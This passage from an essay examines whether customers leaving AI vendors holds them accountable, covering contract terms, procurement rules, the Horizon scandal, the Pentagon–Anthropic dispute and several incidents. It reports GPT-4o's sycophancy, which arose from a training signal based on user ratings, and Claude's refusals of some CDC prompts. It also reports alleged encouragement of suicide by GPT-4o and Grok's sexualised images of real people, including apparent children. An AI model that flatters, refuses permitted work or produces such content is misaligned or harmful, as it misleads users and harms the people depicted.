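There is a reasonable case for liability caps. A vendor that sells the same model for writing advertisements and deciding benefit claims can't easily price the risk of each use, and the deployer knows much more about its own use. Without a cap, vendors might charge everyone more or refuse to sell to benefits offices at all. But Tsoy's result that it matters little who pays assumes real bargaining, and a small office mostly accepts standard terms. The published price per token also doesn't depend on what the tokens are used for.

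### Leaving without giving a reason

A customer of Anthropic can end the agreement at any time by giving notice, without explaining why. Google Cloud customers can do the same, subject to any spending they have committed to. These customers have the easy exit that defenders of market discipline want.

All three agreements also contain a procedure that comes closer to voice. If one side seriously breaks the agreement and doesn't fix the problem within 30 days of a written notice, the other can end the contract. The notice gives a vendor a chance to learn what went wrong and fix it, but a customer that can leave without cause has little reason to send one.

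A customer with a minimum spending commitment has more reason to document a system's faults. Under OpenAI's standard terms, a customer that ends the contract without cause must immediately pay the rest of its commitment. An office that committed to $200,000 for the year and leaves after four months would still owe about $133,000, assuming even monthly payments. It can avoid paying this by showing a serious breach that OpenAI failed to fix. But OpenAI promises so little about quality that a well-documented pattern of wrongful refusals might not count as a breach.

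OpenAI and Google also restrict what customers may say in public. Without permission, neither party to OpenAI's agreement may make public statements about the relationship, and Google's customers may not publish posts or give speeches about their use of its services, beyond saying that they are customers. A current customer that discovers a harmful fault could therefore breach its agreement by warning others. Neither restriction is listed among the clauses that continue after the agreement ends, so a customer that leaves may be free to speak. This is a point in favour of exit, although confidentiality duties may still cover some details.

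Leaving a vendor can also destroy evidence. OpenAI deletes a customer's inputs and outputs within 30 days of the end of the agreement, unless the law requires it to keep them or the customer has arranged otherwise in writing. This protects claimants' privacy, but an office without its own copies would lose the records it needs to find the people the old system wrongly refused.

Anthropic and OpenAI send disputes with customers to private arbitration rather than a public trial, and both bar customers from bringing claims as a group. As a result, other customers may never hear about the fault that led to a dispute.

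### When the vendor leaves first

The vendor can also drop the customer. Anthropic and Google have to give only 30 days' notice, which is less time than many companies in VentureBeat's survey needed to replace a model.

Suspension can come faster. Anthropic may suspend access if it reasonably believes that a customer has broken its rules, that there is a risk to its services, or that continuing would materially raise its costs. It tries to give notice but accepts no liability for the consequences. Google Cloud gives customers 24 hours to correct a breach of its acceptable-use policy and can act immediately in more serious cases. These powers let a vendor stop a harmful use when nobody else in the supply chain may be willing to. But a dispute between the vendor and its customer could also delay decisions for claimants, who have no contract with either.

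Retiring a model raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Google promises 12 months' notice before it discontinues a service, unless it offers a "materially similar" replacement. A newer Gemini model would probably qualify, even if it gave different results on some claims. OpenAI promises to tell customers when an update materially reduces what its services can do, and customers then have five business days to give notice that they are leaving. Anthropic's main terms set no notice period for retiring a model, though its developer documentation has promised at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models.

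The US government gets more protection under the federal version of the agreement, which requires OpenAI to keep working during a dispute, refund prepaid fees if it discontinues a service, and get an authorised official's consent before materially reducing one. This version also removes the arbitration clause and the customer's duty to indemnify OpenAI, and it doesn't cap OpenAI's liability for injury or death caused by its negligence.

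These improvements come partly from legislation, not just from the agencies' bargaining power. According to the government addendum, OpenAI's standard terms conflicted with procurement law, which the company has to accept if it wants to sell to federal agencies. But in place of the indemnity, agencies have to guarantee that their applications won't give rise to outsiders' claims against OpenAI, which could bring back part of the same liability through breach of contract. OpenAI still doesn't promise to correct defects, and the people affected still have no rights under the agreement.

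### Public rules that keep vendors replaceable

Governments have also tried to use purchasing rules to make vendors easier to replace. In Memorandum M-25-22, issued in April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to protect themselves against lock-in when they buy AI. Their contracts should cover knowledge transfer from the vendor, data and model portability, licensing and transparent pricing. Michigan lacked such knowledge transfer when auditors found that it couldn't run its eligibility system without its contractor. But the memorandum doesn't bind states or their Medicaid offices.

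Other parts of M-25-22 give agencies more influence over a vendor they intend to keep. Agencies must arrange for testing and monitoring during the contract, and for the vendor to tell them before it adds new AI features. A companion memorandum, M-25-21, requires agencies to offer people affected by high-impact AI decisions a way to appeal where appropriate. That duty falls on the agency, so an appeal can correct a wrong decision about one person without the vendor learning about it, unless the contract also requires the vendor to investigate.

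An executive order of July 2025 requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral, two standards that are hard to measure. If a vendor breaks the resulting contract terms and doesn't correct the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor the cost of decommissioning the system. Memorandum M-26-04, issued in December 2025, directs agencies to obtain documentation about the model and a way for users to report bad outputs.

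This rule is nearly the opposite of the private contracts, because the vendor has to hear the complaint, gets a chance to fix the fault, and pays part of the customer's cost of leaving if it doesn't. The government designed the rule for political bias, so it may not cover a wrongly refused disability claim. But the mechanism isn't specific to bias, and a benefits office could ask for the same clause with a maximum rate of wrongful refusals in place of neutrality.

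In March 2026, during the dispute over Anthropic's contract terms with the Pentagon, the GSA proposed a standard clause for AI purchases. It would require vendors to report incidents and give the government a licence to use the system for any lawful purpose. The reporting duty would fill one of the main gaps in the commercial agreements. But the licence could weaken another safeguard, because it would make it harder for a vendor to refuse a use it considers harmful.

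The European Union goes furthest in making it easy to leave a vendor. The switching rules in its Data Act have applied since 12 September 2025 and cover cloud and other data-processing services, which probably include most AI models sold over the internet. Vendors can't require more than two months' notice. The vendor then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days isn't technically feasible. Until 12 January 2027 it may charge no more than its own costs for the switch, and after that it may charge nothing. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed lighter rules for custom-built services and for smaller vendors, mainly under contracts signed before the Act applied.

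The switching rules cover only part of the work of switching. The customer is entitled to its data, including inputs and outputs, but the vendor can withhold anything that would reveal its trade secrets, which may include a fine-tuned model. Most of the expense of changing models came from rewriting and retesting the application, which the vendor doesn't charge for.

Under these rules, the old vendor must cooperate with the move and then erase the customer's data, but it doesn't have to explain a fault, repair it for its remaining customers or compensate anybody. Other European laws impose some duties to explain, repair or compensate, but they operate separately from the right to switch. A benefits office could follow the Data Act, leave within three months, and never tell the old vendor which claims its system got wrong.

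### When a city is the customer

Procurement rules can protect people only if a purchase goes through procurement. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 18 employees of seven American cities and found that cities often acquired AI in other ways. Some tools cost too little to trigger a full review. Others came as free trials, or as new features in software the city had bought years earlier.

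The easiest systems to replace may therefore get the least scrutiny. A city can drop a free trial with almost no trouble, which is a good reason not to spend months reviewing it. But the trial can start affecting residents on the first day, and staff may depend on it by the time the city begins to pay. When an AI feature is added to existing software, by contrast, the city can't drop the feature's vendor without also replacing the system that holds its records.

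Employees also said that vendors could decline to answer questions about how a system worked or how well it performed, and that a city had little bargaining power if it was a small part of a vendor's business. Easier switching would therefore probably help a small city less than a large one.

The interviews come from a small, non-random sample, so they show how purchases escape review but not how often. City employees may also blame vendors for gaps that their own departments could have closed.

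One response is for cities to bargain together. The GovAI Coalition, which San José started in 2023, publishes a standard fact sheet for vendors and model contract terms that any member can use. If hundreds of public bodies ask for the same error rates, a vendor that refuses stands to lose a lot of business, even though each of them is a minor customer. Separate clients seemed unlikely to organise complaints in this way. The pressure relies on cities being able to switch vendors, but none has to do so.

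### Horizon, a supplier the Post Office could not drop

Britain's Post Office shows what can happen when replacing a vendor is extremely hard. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most of its branches, under contracts that could make them repay money missing from their accounts. From 1999 the Post Office gave them Horizon, an accounting system from a Fujitsu-owned company. Faults in the software made money appear to be missing when it wasn't. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of offences such as theft and false accounting, mostly in prosecutions that the Post Office brought itself. Others lost their businesses or homes without being convicted.

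Horizon started as a joint project with the government's Benefits Agency, which wanted to pay benefits by card. The agency, one of the two original customers, withdrew in 1999 after long delays, but the accounting software still went into thousands of branches with serious faults.

The Post Office found it much harder to leave Fujitsu. It tried to move to IBM in the mid-2010s but gave up, and a replacement it began building in 2021 fell years behind schedule. In 2025, 26 years after the Horizon rollout began, Fujitsu was still supporting the system under contract extensions.

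Replacing Fujitsu's Horizon system in 2003 would have spared many later victims, provided that the new system was better, but the Post Office would probably not have done so even with an easy alternative. It spent years insisting that Horizon was reliable, and admitting the faults would have undermined its prosecutions. It also demanded the supposed shortfalls from the sub-postmasters, so an error against them could look like money recovered. Market discipline failed first because the Post Office did not mind the harm, and only then because leaving was difficult.

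If the Post Office had quietly switched suppliers in 2003 and the old records had been deleted, the people already convicted might have struggled to prove what had happened. Fujitsu's log of known errors became important evidence, as did its staff's ability to alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had long denied. But keeping the same supplier was not enough to bring out the truth, since the records existed for years while the prosecutions continued.

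Accountability came from the people harmed and from institutions that could compel answers. Sub-postmasters organised, *Computer Weekly* published their accounts in 2009, and 555 of them sued the Post Office as a group. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. The Post Office settled for £57.75m, most of which went on the cost of the litigation. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and a public inquiry gained the power to compel evidence that year. After a television drama in January 2024 caused a public outcry, Parliament passed a law that quashed hundreds more convictions.

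Several Fujitsu employees gave evidence for the Post Office in the group lawsuit, but Fujitsu was not a defendant, just as Deloitte was not a defendant in Tennessee. By mid-2025 the government had paid more than £1 billion in compensation. Paul Patterson, the head of Fujitsu's European business, acknowledged in January 2024 that the company had a moral obligation to contribute. He was answering questions from a parliamentary committee, whose members were not Fujitsu's customers and had no contract to cancel.

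## What vendors did when customers left or threatened to leave

The Post Office could not easily leave Fujitsu and showed little wish to. Several AI vendors have recently had customers leave or say they would. The vendors' responses depended heavily on what those customers wanted, and the most powerful customer wanted its vendor to remove limits that protected other people.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

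Anthropic's Claude was the first leading AI model to run on classified US military networks, and in July 2025 the company won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200m. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed, based on mostly undisputed facts.

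In bargaining with the Pentagon, Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, which barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. Both protected people who are not Anthropic's customers. They were only contract terms, though, because Anthropic can't see what the Pentagon asks Claude to do and can't shut down a model the Pentagon is already running. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

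On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's abilities and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had "many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the government. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Both threats suggest that he could not easily replace Anthropic, despite his claim about other vendors.

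Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal supply-chain risk designation of 3 March was narrower, covering only purchases for national security systems. Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments.

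Losing the Pentagon agreement would have cost Anthropic at most about $100m a year. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, because they were also aimed at its other customers. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the measures. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reports that an investor in defence start-ups told CNBC that ten of his companies had backed away from using Claude for defence work.

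This episode differs from ordinary market discipline because one customer was making others leave, and it was doing so to remove a safeguard, not in response to a fault in Claude.

Anthropic still refused, and its motives are hard to separate. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet handle autonomous warfare reliably, and the company said that giving up the two limits would betray its founding purpose. It might also have lost staff and safety-minded customers if it had given in. As with the honest sellers in the credence-goods experiment, at least some of its behaviour probably didn't depend on what customers would pay for.

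### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon argued that a vendor should not decide which lawful military operations can go ahead. A senior official told Axios (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026) that the two forbidden categories had large grey areas, and that negotiating individual uses or having Claude unexpectedly block some of them was unworkable. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had once suggested that the department could phone to ask for an exception. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful uses.

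This argument has some force as a point about accountability. The Pentagon answers to Congress, the courts and, through the president, voters, while Anthropic answers to none of them for the limits it sets. A vendor with worse judgement could set bad limits.

Anthropic replied that "lawful" is too weak a test where the law is out of date. The Pentagon can already collect information such as social media posts and concealed-carry permits (Axios, *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*, 2026), and surveillance laws did not anticipate software that could combine such records on everyone. Amodei also warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Seventeen former national security officials later supported Anthropic in a court brief, complaining that the Pentagon never explained why it should have a capability for mass domestic surveillance at all (Vincent, *Former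 U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, 2026).

An earlier disagreement, with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), went much better. In 2025 the CDC was using the standard commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. When Anthropic learned of this, it worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. Nothing in the court record suggests that the CDC threatened to leave. The episode partly supports the Pentagon's worry that Claude might block a legitimate task, but it also shows a vendor fixing such a problem after a complaint.

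### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand.

By then the Pentagon had mostly given up its main technical argument, that Anthropic could tamper with Claude during an operation. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining argument was that it distrusted Anthropic, which Lin attributed to the company's statements in the press. On 2 March, Michael had signed a memorandum calling the company an unacceptable threat. Lin pointed out that on 4 March, the day after the designation,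 he emailed Amodei about the draft contract to say "we are very close here".

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., however, refused in April to suspend the designation. The court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interference in military purchasing during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Case*. On 25 September it upheld the designation two to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found no retaliation and thought it reasonable to worry that an "overly constrained" model might shut down during an operation.

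That worry applies even if Anthropic can't access the model after delivery, because a vendor can train a model to refuse requests beforehand. But the Pentagon tests each new version before using it, and other vendors also train their models to refuse some requests. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. If being a black box is enough to justify the label, the government could apply it to almost any AI vendor it has a dispute with.

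On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still open in November. Morse thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor. The courts disagree about whether it could also punish the vendor it was leaving. If the September ruling stands, a vendor that refuses a government customer on ethical grounds risks losing many other customers too.

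### Nearly eight months to replace Claude

The Pentagon was an unusually determined customer, with orders from the president to leave, a very large budget and several vendors eager to take over. Trump and Hegseth still allowed six months to switch, which would have ended in late August, and a memorandum of 5 March gave the department's offices 180 days, until 1 September.

The military reportedly kept using Claude after the order to phase it out, including in operations against Iran (Ticong, 2026, *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*). Air Force Times describes the model as deeply embedded in military work and costly to replace.

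On 31 August, ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's AI portal for unclassified work (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Adding OpenAI's product had taken months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). Classified systems took longer. Michael told reporters on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) reported on 20 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, more than a month after Hegseth's deadline and with no explanation for the delay.

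Accounts also conflict over when work on Maven, a military intelligence and targeting system run by Palantir, moved off Anthropic. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Michael as saying that all the Maven work had moved "months ago", but sources who spoke to the BBC disputed his timing. Michael had led the dispute with Anthropic and had reason to describe the switch as quick and painless. It is unclear who is right, because the sources were anonymous and outsiders can't inspect a classified system.

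The whole migration took nearly eight months, while most executives in Zapier's survey thought they could change vendors in four weeks. Security rules explain part of the difference. Lin's suspension of the ban may also have made the move less urgent, although the Pentagon could still change vendors. Michael blamed the department's reliance on a single model, which he called a mistake regardless of who was right in the dispute. The Pentagon now plans to use several models, so its next threat to leave a vendor should be more believable.

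Michael also said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than either. Yet parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's best models. In April, news reports cited in Lin's order said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos, a new Anthropic model. A vendor can probably refuse a customer more safely when it offers something its rivals can't match.

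### The boycott of ChatGPT

Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for classified military work. The agreement allowed the models to be used for any lawful purpose, although OpenAI said it also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose company had just lost the customer to OpenAI, called the agreement's protections "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked.

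Many ChatGPT users objected. TechCrunch's *ChatGPT uninstalls surged by 295% after DoD deal* (2026) reported estimates from the market-research company Sensor Tower that Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on Saturday 28 February as on the day before. The typical daily change was about 9%. US downloads of Claude rose by 37% on the Friday and by another 51% on the Saturday, and Claude became the top free app in Apple's US App Store.

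These estimates are independent, but they show a change over one or two days, not how many people left. People can also delete the app but keep using the website or paying for a subscription. Within days, the boycott campaign QuitGPT gave a much larger figure of more than 1.5 million people who had "taken action". That included people who had only signed up on its website or shared a message, and nobody outside the campaign could check how many had cancelled a subscription.

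OpenAI changed the agreement quickly. On 2 March its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had rushed the deal, which had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Under the new wording, the military would not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate contract change to use it.

This comes closest, among recent cases, to customers leaving for other people's sake and getting a result. Most of those who deleted the app had no reason to expect that the military would surveil them personally. But OpenAI also faced other pressure. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's two limits, and OpenAI can't easily replace its researchers. Lawyers and journalists had also found gaps in the original terms, which gave OpenAI specific problems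 to correct that it couldn't have identified from the uninstall figures alone.

The concession also cost OpenAI little. If a tenth of the campaign's 1.5 million people were paying subscribers who left for good, OpenAI would lose about $15m, using the earlier rough estimate of $100 in future profit from each. That is small for a company of its size, but far more than the cost of adding a few paragraphs to a contract the Pentagon was willing to amend. OpenAI kept the contract, and a $15m loss might not have justified giving it up.

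The new terms protect only Americans, and only from intentional surveillance, though whether surveillance was intentional can be disputed. The public can't check whether the military follows the terms.

There is little sign that many customers left for good. In YipitData's panel, about four in five people who paid only for ChatGPT at the end of 2025 were still paying six months later, a period that includes the boycott. We can't tell from the card records how much of Anthropic's growth that spring came from the protest. A short protest may be enough when the vendor can give in within days. It would be much less effective against a fault that takes six months to repair, because by then most of the users who objected would have come back or stopped paying attention.

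### A flattering model, withdrawn and then missed

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and made it much more flattering. The updated model praised poor ideas, encouraged people's anger and supported impulsive decisions. Users mocked it and posted examples, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, and this weakened another signal that had kept flattery in check. Before the release, automatic tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly wrong, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update.

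So the measures of customer satisfaction were misleading, and complaints corrected them. A person who gets a pleasant answer clicks thumbs-up, even if the advice is bad. The same person, or another reader of the conversation, can explain in a complaint what is wrong with the advice. Hirschman's preference for people who express their views directly fits this case well. Nobody has shown that customers left in large numbers during those three days, although OpenAI may have feared that they would.

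In August users pushed for the opposite change. On 7 August OpenAI released GPT-5, which it had trained to flatter less, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu the same day. Many people found GPT-5 cold. Some had relied on GPT-4o for writing, others had come to treat it as a friend, and many threatened to cancel. About a day later, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. OpenAI also made GPT-5 warmer, while saying its tests showed no increase in flattery.

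Customers who could leave objected when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o without warning, and the company restored it, so market discipline worked as intended. It is less clear whether getting the model back was good for those customers. On 26 August the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged their son's dependence on it and helped him plan his death. Seven more suits followed in November. Several concerned other suicides, and most blamed GPT-4o's design. OpenAI disputes responsibility, and many people who wanted the model back were presumably at no such risk.

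OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so that was still hundreds of thousands of people, and some of them protested again. This time OpenAI did not reverse its decision, and either of two reasons could have been enough. It had far fewer customers to lose over the model than in August, and the lawsuits had made keeping it more expensive.

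In both protests the users were also the people at risk, which should be the easiest case for market discipline. Yet users strongly demanded that the company remove an agreeable personality and, less than four months later, that it restore one. We can infer from the company's responses how much it cared about keeping its users, but not which users were right.

### Grok's sexualised images

The people harmed by Grok mostly weren't its customers, so they couldn't put pressure on its vendor by leaving. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot built into it, to undress women and children in photographs. Grok posted many of the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 images and estimated that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared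 to show children. xAI makes Grok and owns X, so it controlled both the model and the platform where people used it.

Customers did not leave in protest in noticeable numbers. *The Washington Post* reported Sensor Tower figures showing that average daily downloads of the Grok app were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same part of December. Publicity may explain some of that rise, and not all the new users wanted such images, but the figures gave xAI no commercial reason to stop.

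Governments acted first. On 2 January India ordered X to deal with the images within 72 hours. On 8 January the European Commission ordered the company to keep its documents about Grok, and Britain's prime minister said every option was open. The next day X allowed only paying subscribers to make images through public replies to Grok. Because X holds subscribers' names and card details, the change made abusers easier to trace, but X was now charging for the feature, which a British government spokesman called insulting to victims. People could still make images for free in the separate Grok app.

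Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia blocked it on 11 January. The British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced an investigation on 14 January. Later that day, X said it would stop Grok on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for subscribers, and would block such images elsewhere in places where they are illegal.

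The timing makes a loss of customers an unlikely explanation for either change, but it doesn't prove that regulators caused them, because the press, victims and three US senators who wrote to Apple and Google about their app stores were applying pressure at the same time. Malaysia's block was a kind of forced exit, in which the government removed all the country's users at once and could set conditions for their return. The government restored access on 23 January, after X told it about new safeguards.

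The second fix was incomplete. After the announcement, Reuters reporters asked Grok to alter photographs of themselves and colleagues, often telling it that the person had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of the first 55 prompts and, later in January, for 29 of 43. Rival chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same requests. Switching vendors helps only if their systems differ, and these clearly did. But a user who wants such a picture has a reason to stay with Grok, and the person in the picture has no control over which chatbot that user chooses.

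Government customers did not leave either. The Pentagon signed an agreement with xAI worth up to $200m in July 2025. On 12 January, the day Ofcom opened its investigation, Hegseth announced that Grok would run on the Pentagon's networks, and it joined the AI portal in August. American campaign groups asked the government to suspend its use of Grok, without success. Within two months of Hegseth's announcement, the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic over the company's limits on surveillance and weapons.

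### Naming companies in a public audit

An older case suggests that outsiders can put pressure on vendors without waiting for customers to notice a fault. In February 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's audit *Gender Shades* tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. All three programs made many more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The auditors told the companies what they had found, then published the results with the companies' names.

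*Actionable Auditing* (Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | Named in the first audit | First audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
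| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three companies named in the first audit released new versions within seven months. Amazon and Kairos sold similar products in the same market, and their customers could have read the audit and questioned them about it. Even so, in August 2018 both companies had error rates close to those the first audit had found for their rivals. This suggests being named mattered more than general awareness of the problem.

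The evidence has gaps. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos earlier, so we can't tell whether they had also improved from an even worse starting point. The companies were not randomly assigned to the two groups. The second audit reused the first audit's faces, so a company could have improved more on those faces than on others. Amazon objected that the test measured gender guessing instead of identification, which is what police mostly use such software for.

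Raji and Buolamwini did not measure whether any customer left. The named companies may have feared losing business, but they may equally have been ashamed or worried about lawmakers. The auditors described the fault precisely, identified the group it affected, ranked the companies on the same test and later checked whether they had fixed it, which a departing customer usually doesn't do. A benefits system would be harder to audit this way, because outsiders can photograph faces but can't submit test claims without the office's permission.

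Lower error rates helped the people whom the software had misclassified, but did not address objections to police using face recognition at all. In June 2020, during mass protests in the United States over police violence, IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition, Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to American police until there was a national law. The vendors were turning away willing customers, much as Anthropic later did. Because all three large companies acted within a few days, police had fewer alternatives than if only one had refused, though smaller specialist firms kept selling to them.

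### Lawsuits by American states

The attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following a suit by Florida in June. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that the eight states accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies. It also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms.

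A state can bring such a case even if ChatGPT's usage is rising, as Grok's was, and releasing a popular new model wouldn't end it. If the case goes ahead, the state can demand internal documents and question staff under oath, so OpenAI would be accountable in Bovens's sense. A court could also order changes that apply to every user, including those who never complained.

Lawsuits can have an effect before any judgment. OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT within a week of the Raine family's suit in 2025 and introduced them later that September. But it had already said on the day of the suit that the controls were coming, and press coverage of the case was also adding pressure, so the suit may have affected the timing more than the decision to add them.

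No court has yet ruled on the states' allegations, and the company could settle without admitting anything or publishing its documents. Lawsuits can also be slow. The Workday case was still at the evidence stage after more than three years, long enough for a vendor to replace the model in question several times. Attorneys general also choose their cases, and harm to children attracts far more public attention than errors in disability paperwork.

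How the states framed their complaints also matters for people outside the contract. A claim that OpenAI misled the public about ChatGPT's safety fits the case of a parent who trusted the product, but it fits less well when a woman who never used ChatGPT loses her benefits because an office relied on a model whose vendor expressly promised nothing about its accuracy.
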